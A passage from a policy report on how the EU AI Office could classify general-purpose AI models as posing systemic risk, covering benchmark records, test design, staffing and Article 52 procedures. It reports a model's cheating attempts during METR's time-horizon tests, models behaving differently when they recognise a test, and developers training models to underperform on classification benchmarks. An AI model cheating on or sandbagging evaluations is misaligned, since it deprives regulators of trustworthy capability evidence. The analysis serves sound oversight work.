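The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at METR's doubling time of 89 days. Leaving out the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

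METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. An independent evaluation can therefore depend partly on the provider's own figures.

### What a provider should file with a score

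The two cases, together with the JRC studies, suggest a minimum record for each score.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and whether its safeguards were on | A refusal counts as a failure in many tests, even if the model knows the answer |
| Which questions the evaluator used | Sol's scores of 7.8% and 13.3% probably differ because they come from different sets of games |
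| Prompts, including any worked examples | Most of the best MMLU-Pro results rely on elaborate prompts, such as 32 worked examples with the best of eight answers |
| Harness and tools, including what the model remembers | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Reasoning effort, token limit and cost | A low output limit caused DeepSeek-R1's misleading score in the JRC table |
| Number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them | A model that solves a task 20% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time |
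| How the evaluator scored cheating and interrupted runs, and how many there were | Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours or over 270 |
| Margin of error | An estimate of 71 hours means little if the true value could be 13 |

Most of this information is already in the test logs, so filing it takes little extra work. Providers should also keep the full transcripts. METR could calculate Sol's time horizon in three ways because it knew which attempts involved cheating. The AI Office could not redo such calculations from a final score alone.

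### The incentive to score low

Companies usually want high benchmark scores because they attract customers and investors. Classification gives companies a reason to want low scores, since a high score can bring the duties that apply to systemic-risk models. That reason is weak for a company whose model is above the compute threshold and obviously among the best, but much stronger for a company with an efficient model below the threshold.

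Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish two ways a developer could deliberately get a low score. It could train the model to do worse on the tests, either on all of them or only on the one that lowers the combined score most. Or it could leave the model unchanged and test it badly, with poor prompts or tools. This second method is deliberate under-elicitation, since evaluators use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's best performance.

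A small reduction in a model's score may be enough to avoid classification. In the JRC example, Qwen2.5-72B is above the GPT-4o cut-off by 0.115, so a score about 3.5 percentage points lower on GPQA Diamond would put it on the borderline. The stepwise screening makes evasion even easier. GPT-4o scored 43.9% on GPQA Diamond, where the suggested minimum is 40%. If missing one minimum ends the inquiry, a drop of four points would have ended GPT-4o's screening before the remaining tests.

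### How well the remedies would work

One of several remedies Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest is to prescribe exactly how providers run each test. For question-and-answer benchmarks, their procedure has the model reason step by step without worked examples, and for three of the four it averages three runs. This leaves little room for deliberate under-elicitation. Tests of agents leave more, because performance depends heavily on the harness. Hobbhahn and colleagues require only a command line, a Python tool and an editing tool, arguing that models can be compared without getting the best possible performance from each. The ARC-AGI-3 results weaken that argument, because a basic harness may hold back some models more than others. A fixed procedure also can't stop a provider from weakening the model itself.

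The AI Office could also keep some questions secret. A model trained by its provider to fail the published questions would probably score higher on secret ones of the same difficulty. But with 200 questions in each set and scores around 44%, a difference of less than about 10 points could easily be chance, and detecting a four-point reduction reliably would take more than 1,200 questions per set. It is also difficult to keep questions secret if they pass through the provider's own servers, so the AI Office would have to use its power to have logging switched off, or run the model elsewhere.

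Statistical checks can look for patterns that are hard to explain, such as a model that does well on every science test except the one that counts towards classification. But they can't distinguish deliberate underperformance from a faulty test or a real weakness, and a model that did slightly worse on every test would show no unusual pattern. An odd result is a good reason to ask the provider for transcripts, but it doesn't prove that the provider cheated.

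A whistleblower can provide evidence of intent, which no test can. An employee might know that managers chose the worst of five runs or ordered training to lower a score. According to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), the Commission can interview company staff during an investigation, so it could follow up on such a report. The AI Office can't rely on whistleblowers, though, because it can't control whether anyone comes forward.

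The most effective remedy is to let the regulator's result replace the provider's when it is substantially better. Providers would then gain little from filing a low score, as long as there is a realistic chance of a second test. But Hobbhahn and colleagues limit this rule to tests that use the same methods the provider claimed to use. If a provider honestly reported 62.7% with a basic harness, a regulator that got 99.9% with a better harness could not replace that score. The AI Office could solve this by requiring providers to report a second score using the settings in their own products.

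The higher result is not always more accurate. If the highest figure were always preferred, Sol's result would be more than 270 hours, a figure that counts cheating as success. The AI Office's result should therefore prevail only if it is valid under a scoring rule set in advance.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect concern for reputation to discourage companies from filing low scores. This probably works for tests of general ability, which customers use to compare models, and the AI Office can check whether a company advertises a higher score than it filed. It works badly for tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score on helping with a biological attack is good for a company's reputation.

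None of these remedies fully deals with the possibility that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Who should run the tests

| | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Complete, including the weights and versions without safeguards | None, because it has a stake in the result | Lowest, because it already has the model, staff and software |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the provider or the AI Office arranges | Depends on who grants access, pays and controls publication | Specialist staff and use of the model |
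| AI Office | What its access decision specifies | Independent of the provider | Public money and the time of a small technical staff |

METR's work on Sol shows that a developer can voluntarily give an outside evaluator enough access for a serious test of capability. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and let it read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its own harness.

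The arrangement was less independent than a regulator would need. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR made no changes that it considered problematic, and it could publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR warns that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

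Government evaluators can also test models by agreement with the companies. The UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a British minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The institute works closely with the companies, so this shows that a public body can test many models, but not that it could test a model if the company refused.

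Costs vary much more between types of test than between evaluators. Under the limits Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, running all six of their benchmarks on one model would cost up to $6,000 and take up to 18 days of a skilled person's time. Testing 50 models would cost up to $300,000 and take up to 900 working days, or about four people for a year. ARC Prize spent about $358,500 on 12 runs of a single model, Astra, on one benchmark. Even the cheapest run cost 17 times the JRC limit, so the AI Office would have to use a small selection of the benchmark's games.

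It would therefore make sense for providers to run the general benchmarks and file the full record, and for the AI Office to repeat the tests for models near the cut-off. Retesting ten models twice a year would take up to 360 working days, which is less than two full-time staff work in a year. Outside specialists would be more useful for testing dangerous abilities, provided the AI Office hires them and arranges their access, so that the provider can't block the results.

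### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI Safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen gave these figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

Press estimates are slightly lower. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people, and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a researcher's estimate of about 35 people supervising the most powerful models. The rest of the AI Office works in areas such as robotics, innovation policy and health, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*.

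At the end of July, AP reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It is unclear whether they are in addition to the 40 or so already in the AI Safety unit. If they are, the total would be nearly 80. In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff, about twice that number, to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

A unit of 40 people can easily retest ten models twice a year. Doing the same for 50 models would take about eight people full-time, a fifth of the unit. The unit also has to read risk reports, follow up incidents and investigate breaches. Hiring more people is slow, partly because EU pay scales can't match AI companies' salaries, according to Dagens PS.

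### Contractors, the scientific panel and the lead scientific adviser

The AI Office has also bought outside help. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for technical assistance, divided into six contracts. Four each cover one of the four risks that the Code of Practice always requires providers to assess, and a fifth covers sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI.

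Under these contracts, outside experts model the risks, propose thresholds and build tests. According to the tender notice (European Commission, *artificial intelligence act*), some of the tests will be private to the Commission, so they could serve as the hidden test sets that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will also assess leading models for the AI Office, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio, a member of the consortium, will develop the biological tests and has a similar contract with the US government (SecureBio, 2026).

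The five risk contracts will help most with evidence on dangerous capabilities. They are less suited to showing whether a model's general capabilities match those of the leading models, and they don't provide user counts.

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the scientific panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms, and their expertise includes evaluating capabilities and measuring compute, both of which classification requires. Most work in academia, so the panel is better suited to reviewing methods and evidence than to running tests every month. Two members, Marius Hobbhahn and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, each co-wrote one of the JRC studies. The panel can draw on their knowledge but should have other members review their methods.

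Members of the expert panel may not work for a provider or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Because the rule applies to the experts personally, it may not cover someone whose employer tests models for a provider under contract, as METR did for OpenAI. The declarations are therefore important for identifying such ties.

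The AI Office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. He helps it assess general-purpose models, including through testing and evaluation, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The post was difficult to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, but the European Commission did not announce the appointment until 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began. The Commission also lists him as a member of the scientific panel. If he holds both posts, he should not advise the AI Office on an alert he helped the panel prepare.

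### The burden on small providers

Hobbhahn and colleagues designed their method to keep costs low for providers. A model with a low score on the first test, MMLU-Pro, would not need further testing. The regulator could also supply ready-made tests in Inspect, an open-source testing framework, so small companies would not have to write their own.

Small companies could reasonably object that the cost is not small for them. If a skilled employee costs $700 a day, running all six benchmarks would cost up to $18,600, including staff time, or $37,200 a year if the company repeats them every six months. That annual cost is about 0.5% of training compute spending for a company that spent $7 million, roughly the cost of 10^25 FLOP, and about 5% for one that spent a tenth as much. Stopping after MMLU-Pro would cost only about $3,100 each time.

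These estimates leave out legal advice and more expensive tests of agents. They also assume that the company can spare the employee. A large developer has a team for this work, but in a company of ten people, 18 days of testing may delay the next product.

Exempting all small providers would be a mistake, because they include the efficient developers with little compute that the compute threshold misses. It would be better to exempt only clearly weak models and help small providers test the rest. A small company could run the cheap tests itself and give the AI Office access to run the expensive ones. This would cost the AI Office little if few small companies have models near the cut-off.

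Testing is only part of the cost, because a provider whose model exceeds the cut-off also takes on continuing duties. Under the Code of Practice, it must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risks, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these requirements using the principle of proportionality, which may allow a small company to meet them with fewer people. Even if someone else paid for the tests, these continuing costs would still give a small company just below the cut-off a reason to stay there.

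## From evidence to a decision: designation, rebuttal and revision

Training compute above 10^25 FLOP is enough on its own to put a model in the systemic-risk class. For models below that threshold, Article 52 of the AI Act has the European Commission decide whether evidence such as test results, training records and user counts justifies putting them in the class. The article also lets providers above the threshold argue that their models don't belong there.

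### Rebutting the presumption

Under Article 52(2), a provider may send arguments with its notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The article puts the burden of proof on the provider. If the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, the European Commission must reject them, and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

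Under the guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, so the presumption is wrong in its case. Alternatively, it can accept that the model has such capabilities and argue that they don't create systemic risk.

To show that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, the provider should send benchmark results. If the model isn't finished, the provider can send forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller training runs. The guidelines strongly advise adding any other information relevant to capability, such as the architecture, number of parameters, data curation, training techniques, expected tool use and the length of text the model can process at once. These items cover much of Annex XIII, but not the number of users.

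The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance of rebuttal than the provider of a model with the same scores and five times the compute. Llama 3.1 405B would be a difficult case because it scored well below GPT-4o in the Joint Research Centre (JRC) example, which supports a rebuttal, but its compute was 3.8 times the threshold. The guidelines don't explain how to weigh scores against compute.

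The timing of the rebuttal disadvantages providers whose models turn out badly. They must present their arguments with the notification, which is often due before training ends. A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a model can hardly predict that it will be mediocre. If the finished model disappoints, the provider then has good evidence, but Article 52 provides no second opportunity to present it.

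It is harder to argue that a highly capable model creates no systemic risk. The guidelines reject arguments based on safeguards, because a model that needs safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed. A provider could argue that it offers the model only to a few selected partners, but the Commission might treat that restriction as another safeguard, because the provider could lift it at any time.

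Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file, within the limits of business secrecy. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider.

If the Commission accepts a provider's rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially, or if the original information turns out to have been substantially incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later using the Annex XIII criteria, for example if the model becomes widely used.

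### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model under Article 52(4), on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. That provision covers only alerts about a concrete risk at Union level, not alerts that a model meets the conditions for classification. This makes little practical difference, because the Commission can respond to the second kind of alert by designating the model on its own initiative.

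Article 52(1) provides a separate power to designate a model that the provider should have notified but didn't. The two powers have different consequences.

| How the model enters the class | When the extra duties begin | How they can end |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies it and offers no arguments, or the Commission rejects them | When the model meets the capability condition | Article 52 sets out no procedure |
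| The provider notifies it and the Commission accepts its arguments | When the model meets the capability condition | When the Commission informs the provider |
| The Commission designates it under Article 52(4) | When the Commission informs the provider | Reassessment, which the provider can request after six months |
| The Commission designates it under Article 52(1) | When the model met the capability condition | Article 52 sets out no procedure |

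A designation under Article 52(1) is therefore backdated, and the Commission can also fine the provider for failing to notify. This kind of designation would be difficult to use against an efficient model below the compute threshold because, under the guidelines, only compute can trigger the duty to notify for now, apart from a rule on modified models. A provider that relied on the guidelines could reasonably object to a backdated designation. Article 52(4) is the safer basis for designating efficient models below the threshold.

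Annex XIII gives the Commission little help with the decision itself. It doesn't weight its criteria, and its only cut-off is the presumption about 10,000 business users. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category instead of resolving the uncertainty. That flexibility lets the Commission respond to unusual models, but providers can't predict from the criteria whether a model will be designated.

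In its answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission writes that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation. This suggests that a strong result on one criterion could outweigh weak results on others.

The standard for comparison is also unclear. Article 51(1)(b) requires a model to have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a), which refers to the most advanced models. In the AI Act Service Desk's text, Recital 111 instead compares the model with those "captured by the set threshold". The recital's standard is easier to meet because the threshold now covers many models that are no longer among the most advanced. If the Commission relied on the recital, a provider could object that the article takes precedence.

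There may be no precedent to settle these questions. As of late 2026, no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model by decision is publicly known, though the Commission could have notified a provider of a designation without announcing it.

### Reassessment and the public list

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation under Article 52(4) once six months have passed since the decision. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then, so the provider can't simply repeat its original objections. The Commission must take the request into account and "may decide" to reassess the model, but it isn't required to. If it reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

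For example, if the Commission designated a model on 1 March, the provider could request reassessment from 1 September. If the Commission confirmed the designation on 1 December, the provider could ask again from 1 June the following year. Even with a good case, a provider could therefore have its model designated for over a year, a long time given how quickly developers replace their models.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published, and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. It doesn't specify what each entry must contain or when the first list is due. We found no published list.

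Each entry would need at least the names of the model and its provider. It would also help to state which versions the entry covers, and how and when the model entered the class. A company that modifies someone else's model needs to know whether the original poses systemic risk, because this affects its own duties. Confidentiality matters most for models still in training, since listing one could reveal a product its provider hasn't announced.

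### Three ways to combine the evidence

Suppose a provider trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model averages 64.4% on the four benchmarks in the JRC example, just above GPT-4o's 63.8%, and has 8,000 registered business users in the EU. GPT-4o is too old to be a realistic reference model today, but its published scores make the calculation easy to check.

The Commission could combine these facts by classifying any model that meets at least one trigger, calculating a weighted score, or screening models in stages and requesting more information about those that look important.

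| Rule | Result for the invented model | Models it may wrongly include | Models it may wrongly miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one trigger | In the class | Models with a lucky test result, and weak models with many users | Models whose main strength no trigger measures |
| Weighted score, with equal weights and a cut-off of 1 | Outside the class | Weak models with very many users | Models that are exceptional in only one respect |
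| Staged screening | Undecided until the AI Office repeats the tests | Few, because someone reviews each case | Models that do badly on the first, cheap checks |

**If any one trigger is enough**, the model qualifies on benchmarks alone. It has 60% of the compute needed for the presumption and 80% of the required number of business users. Its average benchmark score is above the cut-off by 0.6 percentage points, which is less than the likely error. If each benchmark score has an independent random error of 2.5 points, the average has an error of 1.25 points, and a repeat test would put the model below the cut-off about one time in three.

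Adding triggers makes this problem worse. If three triggers each wrongly catch 5% of the models that don't belong in the class, and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly catch about 14%. But more triggers also miss fewer of the models that do belong. If each misses 40% of them, only about 6% will get past all three. In reality the misses overlap more than independent errors would, because an efficient model from a small company may have both low compute and few users.

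A simple weighted score can be calculated by dividing each figure by its threshold and averaging the results. This gives 0.60 for compute, 1.01 for benchmarks and 0.80 for business users. With equal weights, the average is 0.80, well below a cut-off of 1. The model would reach the cut-off only if benchmarks had about 97% of the weight, with the rest split equally between compute and business users.

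The result also depends on technical choices with no obvious right answer. Compute varies so much between models that a logarithmic scale might be more sensible. If 10^23 FLOP counts as 0 and 10^25 as 1, the model gets 0.89 for compute and its average rises to 0.90. With a cut-off of 0.85, switching to the logarithmic scale would therefore include a model that was previously excluded.

With a weighted score, popularity can also make up for weak capabilities. A model with 10^24 FLOP, an average benchmark score of 40% and 30,000 business users would score 1.24, far above the invented model. The Commission could prevent this by capping each figure at 1, but then only a model that met all three thresholds could reach a total of 1, and the rule would miss most of the models that designation is meant to catch.

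**Staged screening.** In the first stage, providers would report their compute and business users and run one cheap benchmark. Suppose the AI Office moves to the second stage if compute or business users reach half their threshold, or if the benchmark score is above a set minimum. The invented model meets the tests for both compute and users. Its provider then files full benchmark results with the test conditions, but the results are too close to the cut-off to show which side the model falls on.

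In the third stage, the AI Office repeats the tests itself. Averaging four independent runs would halve the random error to about 0.6 points. The Office would also examine evidence that the average leaves out, such as autonomy, dangerous capabilities and how quickly the number of users is growing. If the repeat tests confirm the score, the Commission can base a designation on a verified result and a substantial user base. If the score drops to 62%, the AI Office can close the case and reopen it if the number of business users passes 10,000.

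Staged screening takes longer than the other two methods, and the first stage can still miss a dangerous model. A model with 10^24 FLOP, 500 business users and a wrongly low benchmark score would be screened out there, even if it were excellent at finding software flaws. The short tests of dangerous capabilities discussed earlier would reduce this risk. Staged screening does let staff spend their time on difficult cases, which matters for an evaluation unit that Stan puts at 36 people.

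Staging also fits the law best. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so the Commission can't designate a model for meeting one trigger and ignore the other criteria. It could use a weighted score as an aid, but would still have to justify the weights to the provider and possibly a court. The most defensible method is to open an inquiry on the basis of any one indicator, but decide only after considering all the evidence.

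### Evidence arrives at different times

The provider of the invented model knows its planned compute before training begins. It gets reliable benchmark results only shortly before release and user numbers only after it. If the number of business users grows by 5% a month from 8,000, it will pass 10,000 in the fifth month.

By then, the case based on capabilities may be weaker, because the model was only just above the reference at release and the AI Office may have raised the reference since. Evidence on capabilities is therefore strongest at release, while evidence on reach becomes stronger later. A rule that required both at once could miss such a model.

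For rebuttals, the guidelines have the Commission compare a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. For designation, neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a date for this comparison. The Commission would need to choose one and apply it consistently, or it could appear to pick the date that suits its case. One practical solution is to assess capabilities at release, keep the record, and reopen the case if the number of users rises sharply.

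Delaying designation is riskier for models with published weights, because the provider can't change or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. If the Commission designates a closed model six months after release, the provider can still add safeguards for every user. The AI Office should therefore do as much of the screening of open models as possible before release, when it has compute figures and early test results but no user numbers.

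### Updates and modified models

Developers keep changing their models after release, so the Commission has to know when a changed model counts as a new one. The guidelines treat everything the same provider does after the large pre-training run, even distillation, as part of one model's lifecycle. A designation should therefore continue to apply when the provider updates the model or gives it a new version number.

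A new pre-training run starts a new model. If that model is also below the compute threshold, the Commission would have to designate it separately, even if it is clearly better than its designated predecessor. After a nine-month investigation, the Commission could designate a model that the provider is about to replace. The AI Office could save time by asking about planned successors during the first investigation.

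When another company makes the changes, however, the guidelines treat that company as a new provider only if its work significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion, described earlier, is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expected few modifications to meet this criterion in 2025.

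If a modification of a systemic-risk model meets the one-third compute threshold, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the extra duties. If the original is not a systemic-risk model, the modified model may still become one through its total compute. Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Adding a third of that brings the total to about 1.05 × 10^25, so any company that modified Qwen enough to become its provider would also pass the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

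When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it can be unclear who made the modification. The customer chooses the data, but the original provider usually runs the training and keeps the weights. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would often make the original provider responsible.

A rule based on compute can miss important changes in what a model can do. The post-training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took about a quarter of the compute used to train V3. If another company had done this work, its compute would have been below the one-third indicator, even though the model's capabilities changed greatly. The Commission could still treat the result as a new model because one-third is only an indication, but it would need evidence that the capabilities had changed.

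One of the six external studies that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025 proposes a framework for using changes in a modified model's behaviour to decide whether it counts as a new model.

Comparing behaviour would require testing the original and modified models with the same questions, tools and settings. With the random error assumed above, the two average scores would need to differ by about 3.5 points before the AI Office could be reasonably confident that the change was real. Average scores alone would not be enough, because removing a model's safeguards can make it more dangerous without changing its score in maths or science.

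Testing every modified model would be excessive because there are far more of them than original models. A sensible compromise would be to keep the compute indicator for routine cases and require a comparison with the original model's behaviour when a modification removes safeguards, adds tools or uses specialised data such as biological sequences.

### When better models overtake an old one

The guidelines confirm that high-impact capabilities don't refer to a fixed level, so in principle a model should lose its systemic-risk classification once newer models are clearly more capable.

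This is straightforward only for models designated under Article 52(4). Their providers can request reassessment and argue that newer models have overtaken theirs, which is an objective reason that has arisen since the decision. But the other Annex XIII criteria may still support designation. An older model can have many more users than when the Commission designated it, because companies that have built products on a model are often slow to replace it.

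Models above 10^25 FLOP have no equivalent procedure. Their training compute never falls, so the presumption continues to apply, and providers can rebut it only when they notify the Commission. A model that was among the best in 2024 could remain in the class for as long as it is on the market, while a newer, more capable model is left out because it was trained with less compute.

The transition period makes this clearer. According to the Commission's FAQ, models released before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, would be three years old by then. If Meta first notified it at that point, it could argue that the model was no longer among the most advanced. A provider that had notified a similar model earlier would already have used its only opportunity.

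Old models could reasonably be kept in the class, since a model that could help someone attack a hospital's network in 2026 can still do so in 2028 unless hospitals have improved their defences. But an attacker in 2028 would probably use a newer model, so supervising the old one would prevent less harm. The Act's definition favours releasing old models, because it depends on how a model compares with others and not on what it can do in absolute terms.

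A procedure for leaving the class would fit that definition. The Commission could let every provider, not only those with designated models, request reassessment on the same terms. It could grant the request when the model falls clearly below the reference, has no unusual dangerous capabilities and has relatively few users. Changing Article 52 would require new legislation, but the Commission could explain in its guidelines how it would treat such requests.

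### Changing the rule for every model

A designation applies to one model. If the Commission repeatedly designates the same kind of model, it can change the general rules through a delegated act. Under Article 97 of the Act, the European Parliament or the Council can block the delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

| Instrument | What the Commission can do | Who is affected |
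|---|---|---|
| Designation under Article 52(4) | Place one model in the class | One provider |
| Delegated act under Article 51(3) | Change the compute threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators | Every provider whose model meets the new conditions |
| Delegated act under Article 52(4) | Specify and update the Annex XIII criteria | Providers whose models the Commission considers designating |

Adding a benchmark under Article 51(3) could solve several problems with efficient models. If a delegated act set a score that created a presumption of high-impact capabilities, the provider of a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would know when it had to notify the Commission. The provider would then have to rebut the presumption, so the Commission would not have to build a case for each model. Recital 111 also allows thresholds to take into account how many users a model may affect, which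 gives some support for combining a benchmark with a measure of reach.

A benchmark written into law, however, is slow to replace. Several of the tests in the JRC example became much less useful within months. The delegated act could instead specify how the AI Office selects benchmarks and sets the cut-off, and leave the current list to a document that the Office updates every six months. A provider might object that this delegates too much to the Office, so the act would need to set clear limits on what the Office can change.

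The power to amend Annex XIII is narrower. The Commission can specify and update the criteria "set out in that Annex", so it could define who counts as a registered business user or decide whether to count a model's active parameters. It is less clear that the Commission could add a new criterion, such as how easily users can remove a model's safeguards.

If the Commission raised the compute threshold to, for example, 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would lose the presumption but would still belong in the class if it matched the most advanced models. The Commission would then have to prove that the model matched them. Without a benchmark trigger, raising the threshold would therefore make the Commission rely more on case-by-case designation, the least developed part of the system.

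### The threshold review

The Commission has considered changing the threshold for some time. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states about its plans on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules.

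The internal note of February 2026 described earlier put this review ahead of work on the systemic-risk criteria. The procedural rules for enforcement were at the top of its list, according to LexisNexis, and the Commission completed them in time for them to enter into force in August. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold.

The AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows that the Digital Omnibus left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. No delegated act is known to have changed the threshold, added benchmarks or amended Annex XIII since then, but that text would not show one adopted later.

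The exact number of models that now exceed the threshold is uncertain. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) puts it at more than 30, citing the research group Epoch AI at second hand. An earlier article on the same site gave Epoch AI's April count as 12 "notable" models, a term the site's summary does not define.

The number is unlikely to have more than doubled in a month, so the two counts probably cover different sets of models. The May article also puts annual growth in compute at 44-fold, about ten times Heim and Koessler's estimate, which is another reason to treat its figures with caution.

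The higher count would fit Bertuzzi's April forecast. Outside counts also rely on estimates for closed models, whereas the Commission has the notifications that providers must send. Publishing the list required by Article 52(6) would show how many models providers have notified, apart from any the Commission has to keep confidential.
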